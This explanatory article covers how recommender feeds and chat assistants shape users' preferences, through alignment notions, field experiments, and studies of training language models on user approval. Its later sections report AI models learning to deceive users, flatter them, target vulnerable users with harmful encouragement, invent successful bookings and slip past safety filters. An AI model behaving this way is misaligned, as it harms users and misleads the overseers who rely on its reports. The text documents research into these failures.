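| Energized Diana | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Diana as she is at each step | 800 | 100 |

Diana's earlier and later selves give opposite verdicts on the same ten decisions. Scoring each step by how she feels at the time favours the nudges, because the first subtracts 100 and the next nine add 900.

The case of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, has the same numbers as Diana's, with conspiracy material in place of the nudges. Many people would side with the energized Diana and with the original Bob. But no rule that uses only these numbers can give both answers, because it has to treat the two cases the same way.

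One could object that the numbers leave out morally relevant facts. Bob's new tastes may rest on false beliefs, while Diana's rest on having exercised. Designers could try to include such facts, for example by judging each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues accept that the puzzle arises partly from an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could collect every relevant fact for a system as open-ended as a social media feed, which might influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

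A bolder reply is that the system should convert Bob because 800 is more than 100. This assumes that the original Bob's points and the converted Bob's points measure the same thing and can be added, which philosophers and economists dispute. Adding them also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob scored the first exposure at −1,000, the total for converting him would fall to −100 and the system would leave him alone. The converted Bob could then reverse the result by raising his own scores, and this could go on indefinitely.

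### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which are rules for what an AI system should maximize when a person's reward function can change. The table applies them to Diana and Bob over ten decisions. At the start, Diana is tired and Bob has not yet been converted.

| Notion | What it maximizes | Nudge Diana, convert Bob? | Main fault |
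|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as judged at that step | Yes | Rewards changing people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Every step as judged at the end | Yes | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | Every step as judged at the start | No | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step as judged by the self who would exist without the system | No | Gives no credit for improving on natural change |
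| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if preferences develop as they would without the system | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | No | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step as judged by a self that designers choose | Depends on the self | Requires designers to know which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Benefits that leave no possible self worse off than inaction | No | Often permits only inaction |

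None of the rules distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's, and each has other problems. Final reward restricts a system the least. One exposure is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because the rule counts only Bob's judgment after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where people judge an answer after reading it.

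Several rules that protect Bob fail in other cases. The initial reward, like the frozen model, would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. The natural shifts reward and the privileged reward can both push the aspiring poet into a life he comes to dislike, because they may score that life by an ambition he no longer has.

Constrained real-time reward rules out any policy that would change how a person's preferences develop. This protects the poet as well as Bob, but in most of the researchers' examples the only policy left is to do nothing. An education app or a therapy chatbot could hardly do its job under this constraint, since people often use them to change.

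ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, is short for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, the rule selects one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. It allows influence that every self would welcome. But a single nudge leaves the tired Diana 110 points worse off than if she were left alone, so it is ruled out however much the energized Diana would gain.

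*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this that protecting every possible self makes alignment trivial unless designers also specify how to evaluate preference changes. It argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Carroll and colleagues largely agree. They write that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

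The penalized objective from 2022 is a mixture of real-time, initial and natural shifts reward. With equal weights, nudging Diana ten times scores 800 − 1,000 − 1,000 = −1,200, while leaving her alone scores 100 + 100 + 100 = 300. The mixture would protect Bob, but it would also leave Diana on the couch. Different weights could reverse both decisions, but not just one of them.

Three of the rules also need a definition of inaction, which is hard to give for a feed. A blank screen is not a serious option, and any order of posts influences people somehow. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction because a site ranking posts by users' votes might show it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A platform could instead count its existing engagement-based feed as inaction and describe that feed's effects as natural.

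Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single best rule, but point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. They suggest that future models should include people's preferences about their own preferences. Diana might want to become someone who enjoys exercise, and Bob might want never to become a conspiracy theorist, even though each would be content after the change. Some of Allcott and colleagues' participants expressed such a preference when they limited their own future screen time. A platform could ask users about similar preferences for their feeds, and the answers would be most useful from new users, whom the feed has had little chance to influence.

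## What experiments with real users have found

In a simulation, researchers decide in advance how users will react to a feed. Experiments on people can show how real users react, and commentators cite them in support of three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Feeds change people's opinions, tastes or habits.
- Ranking by engagement changes people differently from other ways of ranking.
- A recommender has learned to change people because the change increased its reward.

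Researchers can test whether feeds change people by altering any part of a feed and measuring the effect on users. To isolate the effect of engagement ranking, they have to compare it with another ranking. To show that a recommender learned to change people, they also need evidence about its training, because a feed can change people even if training doesn't reward the system for doing so.

### Predicted ratings and people's own ratings

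Some recommender systems display a prediction of how much a user will like an item. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether such predictions change the ratings people then give. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 paid participants watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told most of them that a recommender had predicted a rating of 1.5 or 4.5, but had made up both numbers. Some people saw the prediction before the episode and others afterwards.

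| Prediction shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5, before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5, after watching | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, after watching | 2.88 |
| 1.5, before watching | 2.78 |

Among people who saw the prediction first, those shown the high number gave ratings 0.70 points (0.71 standard deviations) higher than those shown the low one. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the difference fell to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. So people weren't simply adjusting their ratings towards any number they saw.

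The second experiment, with 197 people, used a real recommender that predicted each person's ratings from their opinions of other shows. The researchers secretly raised some predictions by 1.5 points and lowered others by the same amount. Relative to the original predictions, people who saw a raised prediction gave ratings 0.52 points (0.53 standard deviations) higher than people who saw a lowered one. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or subtracted from a displayed prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 points in the same direction.

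The journal version of this work, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), concludes that people's preference ratings are malleable, though it is less clear whether the preferences themselves are. In the first experiment, the prediction had about as much effect when people saw it after the episode, too late to influence how much they enjoyed watching, as when they saw it before. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the number influences people while they are choosing their answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants gave their ratings straight away, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted even a day.

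The same team found that displayed recommendations anchor how much people are willing to pay as well as how they rate items, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*.

Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a show 3 stars but the system predicts 4.5. If each point of difference pulls her rating up by 0.35, she gives it about 3.5, so the measured error is 1 instead of 1.5. If the system then used each rating as its prediction for the next similar show, she would rate the next two about 3.2 and 3.1. The mistake would fade with retraining, unlike the feedback loop described earlier, in which a user's interest doubled. Most video and social feeds don't display predicted ratings, so these experiments provide little evidence about how such feeds affect people.

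### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics on several experiments with its feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform and lasted three months.

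The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also reduced the amount of uncivil content they saw and showed them more posts from moderate friends. The researchers still detected no significant effect on political polarization, knowledge or other key attitudes.

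Two related experiments reduced reshared posts and content from politically like-minded sources on Facebook. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that they didn't detectably change political attitudes either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of trying to depolarize people by changing news-feed algorithms.

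A null result from a large experiment is informative. With 10,000 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations. If three months without ranking had greatly affected the average participant, the researchers would very probably have detected the effect.

Critics dispute what can be concluded from this. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking around the election to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news. For part of the experiment, participants who kept the ranked feed therefore saw a version meant to show less of this news than usual. This limits what the comparison between the two groups shows about Facebook's ranking at other times, though it doesn't invalidate the comparison.

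Another problem is that the chronological feed changed several things at once. It showed people fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones. If both kinds make people more hostile, the two changes might have cancelled out. The experiment can't show whether that happened or whether neither change had any effect.

Some critics also distrust research that depends on a platform's cooperation. Science Media Centre Spain notes that Meta both funded the work and collaborated on it. But Meta's cooperation let the researchers change the feeds directly and recruit far more people than independent teams usually can.

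The best-supported objection is that the participants had already used ranked feeds, often for years, before the experiment began. If ranking has lasting effects, removing it may change little even if introducing it changed a lot.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this on X without the company's cooperation. In 2023 users could choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts by accounts they followed. The main sample was 4,965 American users, about a quarter of whom were already using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it.

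This let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the main effects of switching it on.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
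| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. No effect of switching off was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

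Switching the algorithm on therefore made people's opinions on current issues more conservative but did not change their party loyalties. For example, about 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The intervals are wide, so the effect on overall attitudes could be quite small or nearly twice the estimate. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

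Switching the algorithm off didn't move attitudes back. The figures for overall attitudes imply a 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.06, so a reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely for the people in that half of the experiment.

The researchers think whom people follow is part of the explanation. A browser extension recorded the first hundred posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one had 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations.

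People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). As a result, if they had gone back to the chronological feed, about 24% of the posts they saw would have come from conservative accounts, compared with 15% for people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before.

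This could explain the result at Meta, where people who lost the ranking kept the friends and accounts they had gathered while using it. But nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it didn't directly test whether the effect wears off. Also, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than those who started on the algorithmic feed. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that people who want more control over their feeds may also react to them differently.

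A better test would move people from the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks, then randomly return half of them. If those who went back still had the same attitudes as those who stayed on the ranked feed, the effect would have lasted. The researchers could also ask some of those who went back to unfollow the accounts they had started following, to see how much of the effect depends on those accounts.

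The experiment is also limited as a test of engagement ranking. Unlike the chronological feed, X's ranked feed reorders posts and adds posts by accounts the user doesn't follow. The conservative tilt might come from predicted engagement, the supply of posts on X, or decisions by the company. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, so the same kind of ranking might push people in another direction on another platform.

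### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, varied only the ranking of posts that express antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Their tool uses a large language model to find these posts and moves them up or down in a person's X feed as it loads. They tested it for ten days on 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign.

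People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern University. The tool reordered posts without removing any, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said that participants couldn't notice the reordering.

The effect is small, but it took only ten days to appear. The experiment was too short to show whether a year of such a feed would have a much larger effect or whether people would get used to it after the first week.

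These results and the earlier ones from Facebook and Instagram come from experiments that changed different things, so it seems too strong to say they contradict each other, as Science Media Centre Spain does. Guess and colleagues removed the ranking, which altered the mix of posts in many ways at once. Piccardi and colleagues kept X's ranking and moved only hostile posts. Hostile posts can affect people's feelings even if replacing the whole feed does not.

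The results are harder to reconcile with Gauthier and colleagues' feed-switching experiment on X. Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking on Twitter showed people more hostility towards political opponents. If seeing more hostility makes people feel colder towards the other party, switching on the ranked feed should make them more polarized. Yet the feed-switching experiment found no such effect, with an implied 95% interval of about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a change of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations, well outside that interval.

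Several things could explain this. The reranking tool may have changed how much hostility people saw by more than switching between X's two feeds did. The ranked feed also contained more entertainment, which might have offset some of the hostility. Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization with party loyalty, which rarely changes within weeks. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than these deeper identities.

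Multiplying the results of separate studies doesn't give the effect of a whole feed. Engagement ranking increases hostility in the feed, and hostility in the feed can make people feel colder toward the other side, but these two findings don't establish that engagement ranking polarizes people overall.

### Why X promotes posts that users object to

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined why ranking promotes posts that users object to. The researchers surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They used a browser extension to collect posts from each person's ranked and chronological feeds, then compared the values expressed in the posts with the person's own.

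Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that people generally followed accounts that reflected their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. The researchers trace this to replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to posts that clash with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes.

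A calculation shows how a few replies could have this effect. Suppose a user reacts to 100 posts. She likes 93 that she agrees with and replies to 7, of which 5 make her angry. If a reply counts as much as 30 likes, the five angry replies add 150 points, nearly as much as the 153 points from everything else. Posts that anger her then provide about half of the signal the system learns from, although they account for only 5% of her reactions.

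Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. The researchers' own account, in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, is narrower. They write that people engage with plenty of posts that reflect their values, and that only their replies lean towards posts that clash with those values.

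The study was observational and randomized neither the feeds nor the weight of a reply. This matters most for its finding that the posts the algorithm promoted were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers' evidence suggests that Democrats object more than Republicans do to the posts they reply to, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

But a general tilt toward conservative posts on X could produce the same pattern. In the feed-switching experiment, the algorithm promoted conservative posts to Democrats as well as to Republicans and independents. That would create more conflict with Democrats' values even if the algorithm ignored replies. Ziv Epstein told Gault that there might be more right-wing content on X. X could test the two explanations by ignoring replies when it ranks posts for a random group of users. If the gap between Democrats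 and Republicans stayed the same in that group, replies would not be its main cause.

The study is useful evidence about what engagement ranking selects. The researchers measured the match between people and their feeds, so the study doesn't show that the feeds changed anyone's values. A system that shows a user provocative posts because she already replies to them is exploiting an existing habit. X has also changed how it treats replies since the data were collected.

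### What YouTube recommends and what viewers choose

People who watch a lot of partisan videos on YouTube also receive many recommendations for them. This could mean that the recommender leads viewers to such videos, or that it responds to what they were already choosing. Researchers can't distinguish between the two using viewing logs alone.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from users' own choices. A bot first watches the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube treats it much like that person. One copy of the bot then watches what the person watched next, while other copies follow a fixed rule for choosing among YouTube's recommendations. The difference between the copies shows what the person's own choices add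 to the recommender's influence.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, and the difference was largest for the users who watched the most partisan content. In another test, bots with a history of partisan videos switched to moderate ones. After about 30 moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video no longer reflected the earlier history, though the home page adjusted more slowly. The researchers conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating influence.

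This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender, at the time of the study, generally drew people towards extremes. But a bot has no opinions or tastes to change, so the method can't measure how recommendations affect people. It also treats a viewer's history as the starting point, so if earlier recommendations had helped to form her tastes, the method would attribute that influence to her own choice.

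*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site that the researchers built to resemble YouTube. Some participants received balanced recommendations and others received politically slanted ones, both based on YouTube's real recommendations. Participants then chose what to watch, and the researchers measured their views on policy.

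Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on these views. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to people who claim that recommendation algorithms polarize users. That is reasonable for claims about the immediate effect of a slanted list, but less so for claims about years of use, since participants spent only a short time on the site and could not follow accounts or build habits there.

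### Why the results differ

The main experiments changed different things, for different lengths of time.

| Experiment | What the researchers randomized | People | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues, first experiment | Displayed prediction | 206 | One session | Ratings 0.7 points apart on a 5-point scale |
| Guess and colleagues | Removal of ranking | Over 20,000 per platform | 3 months | Less use, no detectable change in attitudes |
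| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Introduction of ranking | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Removal of ranking | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Position of hostile posts | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points out of 100 in warmth |
| Liu and colleagues | Slant of recommendations | Nearly 9,000 | Short sessions | Limited effects on policy views |

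Whether users start with a ranked feed seems to matter more than how long the experiment lasts. The experiment that introduced ranking found a change in attitudes, while both that removed it found none. Duration alone doesn't explain the differences, because a ten-day experiment found an effect and a three-month one did not. Results also depend on whether researchers isolate one kind of post or replace the whole feed.

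The results also depend on the outcome measured. Most of these experiments measured political attitudes, which family, friends and television also influence. People may have much weaker views about hobby videos or musicians, so a feed might change those tastes more easily. The extra late-night viewing after the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform would not have appeared in a survey about politics. The new follows on X are also a change in behaviour, and they partly determine what a user sees afterwards.

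All these experiments also assign individuals to feeds, so they can miss effects on a whole population. Suppose engagement ranking leads creators to make 15% of their posts hostile instead of 10%. Researchers then move 1% of users to a chronological feed. The creators still write for the other 99%, so 15% of the posts available to both groups are hostile, and comparing the groups can't reveal the increase from 10%.

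People also influence one another. Suppose a feed directly moves each user's opinion by 2 points, and each user also moves by half the average change among her friends. If researchers change the feeds of a few scattered users, whose friends mostly keep their old feeds, they will measure an effect of about 2 points. If everyone's feed changes, the total effect x satisfies:

x = 2 + 0.5x

This gives 4 points, twice the experimental estimate. Social influence could also reduce the effect, if friends who disagree with a user pull her back towards her earlier views. Researchers could measure such effects by randomizing whole towns or schools instead of individuals, though online friendships cross those boundaries.

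### Whether a recommender learned to change its users

The experiments give fairly strong evidence that feeds can change people. Reranking hostile posts changed users' feelings, and X's ranked feed changed opinions and which accounts people followed. The studies in which people left Facebook also suggest this, though participants gave up the whole service and not just its ranking.

There is weaker evidence that ranking by engagement affects people differently from other kinds of ranking. Milli et al. and Epstein et al. show that it selects different posts, but neither study followed the effects on people over time. The feed-switching experiments did, but they compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. To isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, researchers would have to rank the same pool of posts in two ways, for example by predicted reactions and by what users say they want to see,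 and then compare users' opinions and tastes after several months.

None of these experiments varied how a recommender was trained, so they don't test whether a system learned to change people because doing so increased engagement. On X, the ranked feed increased engagement and led people to follow new accounts, which might keep them engaged later. But a myopic recommender, one that optimizes only for immediate reactions, could have the same effect. It shows a post because the user is likely to react to it now, she decides to follow its author, and she keeps seeing that author's posts. X's published ranking formula has no explicit term for how a post might change the user.

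A company could run a more direct test by training two recommenders on the same logs with the same long horizon. One would be trained with the ordinary reward for engagement, and the other with a reward that excludes engagement that came from changing users' preferences, as in the path-specific method described earlier. The company would randomly assign users to the two systems for several months, then show everyone the same posts and compare the two groups' reactions.

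If users of both systems had changed by the same amount, the changes would probably be a side effect of showing people what they already liked. If users of the ordinary system had changed more, in ways that made them click more, that would be evidence that the reward for changing people had influenced what the system learned. The company would also need to check that the second system hadn't simply become worse at finding good posts, which it could do by comparing new users' reactions to each system on the first day, before either had much chance to change them.

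Political surveys would be a poor measure for such a test, because training on engagement rewards any change that makes people click more, and most such changes have nothing to do with politics. If a system turned people who liked documentaries into fans of celebrity clips, their views on immigration or the war in Ukraine might not change.

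## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions

Outside researchers can't run that test on a feed, because only the company can retrain its recommender. They can run a similar test on a chat assistant, because several companies publish language models that anyone can download. Researchers can train one of these models on users' reactions and compare it with the original.

### What changes when the system writes the message

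A feed can only choose among existing items, so if no post would persuade a particular woman to quit her job, the feed can't show her one. A chat assistant can write the argument for her and then answer her objections.

An assistant also learns about people from what they tell it, because they explain themselves when they ask for help. Alice and Bob looked identical to a recommender because they clicked on the same political articles, but their reasons differed, and an assistant could tell them apart after one sentence.

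| | Feed | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Choose and order existing items | Write any text and sometimes use tools, such as a booking system |
| What it knows about the user | Clicks, watch time and other logged behaviour | What the user writes, sometimes with memories of earlier conversations |
| Rewards from users | Likes, watch time, sometimes return visits | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two answers |
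| Other rewards | A few, such as penalties for content farms | Many, such as correctness and safety |
| How far ahead rewards from users reach | Usually one item or one session | Usually one reply or one conversation |

Companies used to rely mainly on paid annotators to rate an assistant's answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that ratings from ordinary users are attractive because they are free, keep arriving, and let a company adapt the assistant to each person's tastes. But users reveal a lot about themselves before they rate anything, so the model can learn which tricks work on people like them. With paid annotators, the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

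### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model decided which replies those users would rate up or down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely, and the next round began with new conversations. Recommender systems go through a similar cycle of deployment and retraining.

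The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which users would plausibly reward bad behaviour.

| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | Apparent success, although the booking tool had failed | Report a booking that didn't exist, or talk the user out of the trip |
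| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | Nudge the user towards trying it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree with even the most extreme ones |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice and political conversations. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the original model, learned similar behaviour.

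Every simulated user in these runs rewarded the harmful replies, which seems unrealistic for people seeking therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their background and give it to them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe those users as gullible.

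A calculation shows why training favours models that target vulnerable users. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of honest advice about drinking and 10% approve of encouragement to drink. Among the vulnerable 2%, the figures are 30% and 90%. Giving everyone honest advice then gets approval 69.2% of the time, and giving everyone encouragement gets it 11.6% of the time. Giving encouragement only to the vulnerable and honest advice to everyone else gets the highest approval, 70.4%. A company that looked only at the average would see a gain of about one percentage point over honest advice for everyone, and companies launch changes that bring gains of that size.

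The therapy model earned this reward by exploiting a weakness the user already had, so it didn't need to change anyone. The advice conversations come closer to user tampering, because the model raised the user's later ratings by influencing what she did between messages.

Most of this happened over very short horizons, in conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They suspect their training method was too weak for long horizons, so the experiment does not show how much more harmful behaviour a better method would produce.

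The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated users, so the experiment also doesn't measure how many real users would reward such replies. It does show that a model can learn to give them even when few users are susceptible. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on real people's ratings learned to mislead the raters about whether an answer was correct.

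### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data, the therapy model kept most of its harmful behaviour. But the model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so the remedy made it look safer than it was.

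Those tests were poor at finding the problem. Training on users' approval often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A test made of ordinary questions is unlikely to trigger behaviour that the model shows only to a few people. To find it, someone has to read conversations like the ones used in training, and usually only the company has those.

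The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model then learned to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed these replies because they look like ordinary conversation, and a user would probably miss them too.

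The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not involved written reasoning. A company that checked this reasoning for bad intentions would therefore have found few.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

A milder version of this happened with ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

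The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.64. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI has not published the weights it gives these signals.

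User ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its account supports the view that the ratings contributed, but doesn't measure how much.

OpenAI's review process before the launch had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. Users' reactions had shaped both the reward and the test that was supposed to catch a bad reward, so the test couldn't catch errors it shared with the reward.

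In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Companies that run feeds made a similar change when they moved from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for return visits. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction may well discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would not discourage flattery that keeps them coming back.

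User preferences were already important to GPT-4o's training before this update. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

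### What companies say they measure

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began to describe its goals in ways that seem to reject those of engagement-optimizing feeds. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT was useful.

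OpenAI repeated part of this when it announced advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that ads do not influence answers. In March 2026 it announced that it would soon extend its advertising trial beyond the United States, saying that the ads had not affected measures of consumer trust and that people dismissed them at a low rate.

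These promises rule out only one measure. Return visits can mislead too, as the model of Kleinberg and colleagues showed. OpenAI has also set targets for usage. In October 2025 its executives wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo. This doesn't show that return visits are part of the training reward, but they could still influence which versions OpenAI launches, as they do at companies that run feeds.

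In June 2026, according to *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026), a leaked memo showed that a Microsoft vice president had given his team the goal of making people "addicted" to Scout, a new assistant. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff that this was "absolutely a non goal", and a spokesman said that the company wanted to give people time back, not increase screen time. The episode shows a disagreement within Microsoft about what to aim for, but not what the company trains Scout on.

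### Messages that compete for an audience

Assistants also write for people other than the user, such as customers and voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over such audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

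For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the ones chosen. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
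|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Deceptive" here means misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models.

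Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, the 188.6% increase that is the paper's best-known figure. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so training for engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful. The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. For example, it reports a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the version of Llama that achieved that gain became only 5.7% more deceptive.

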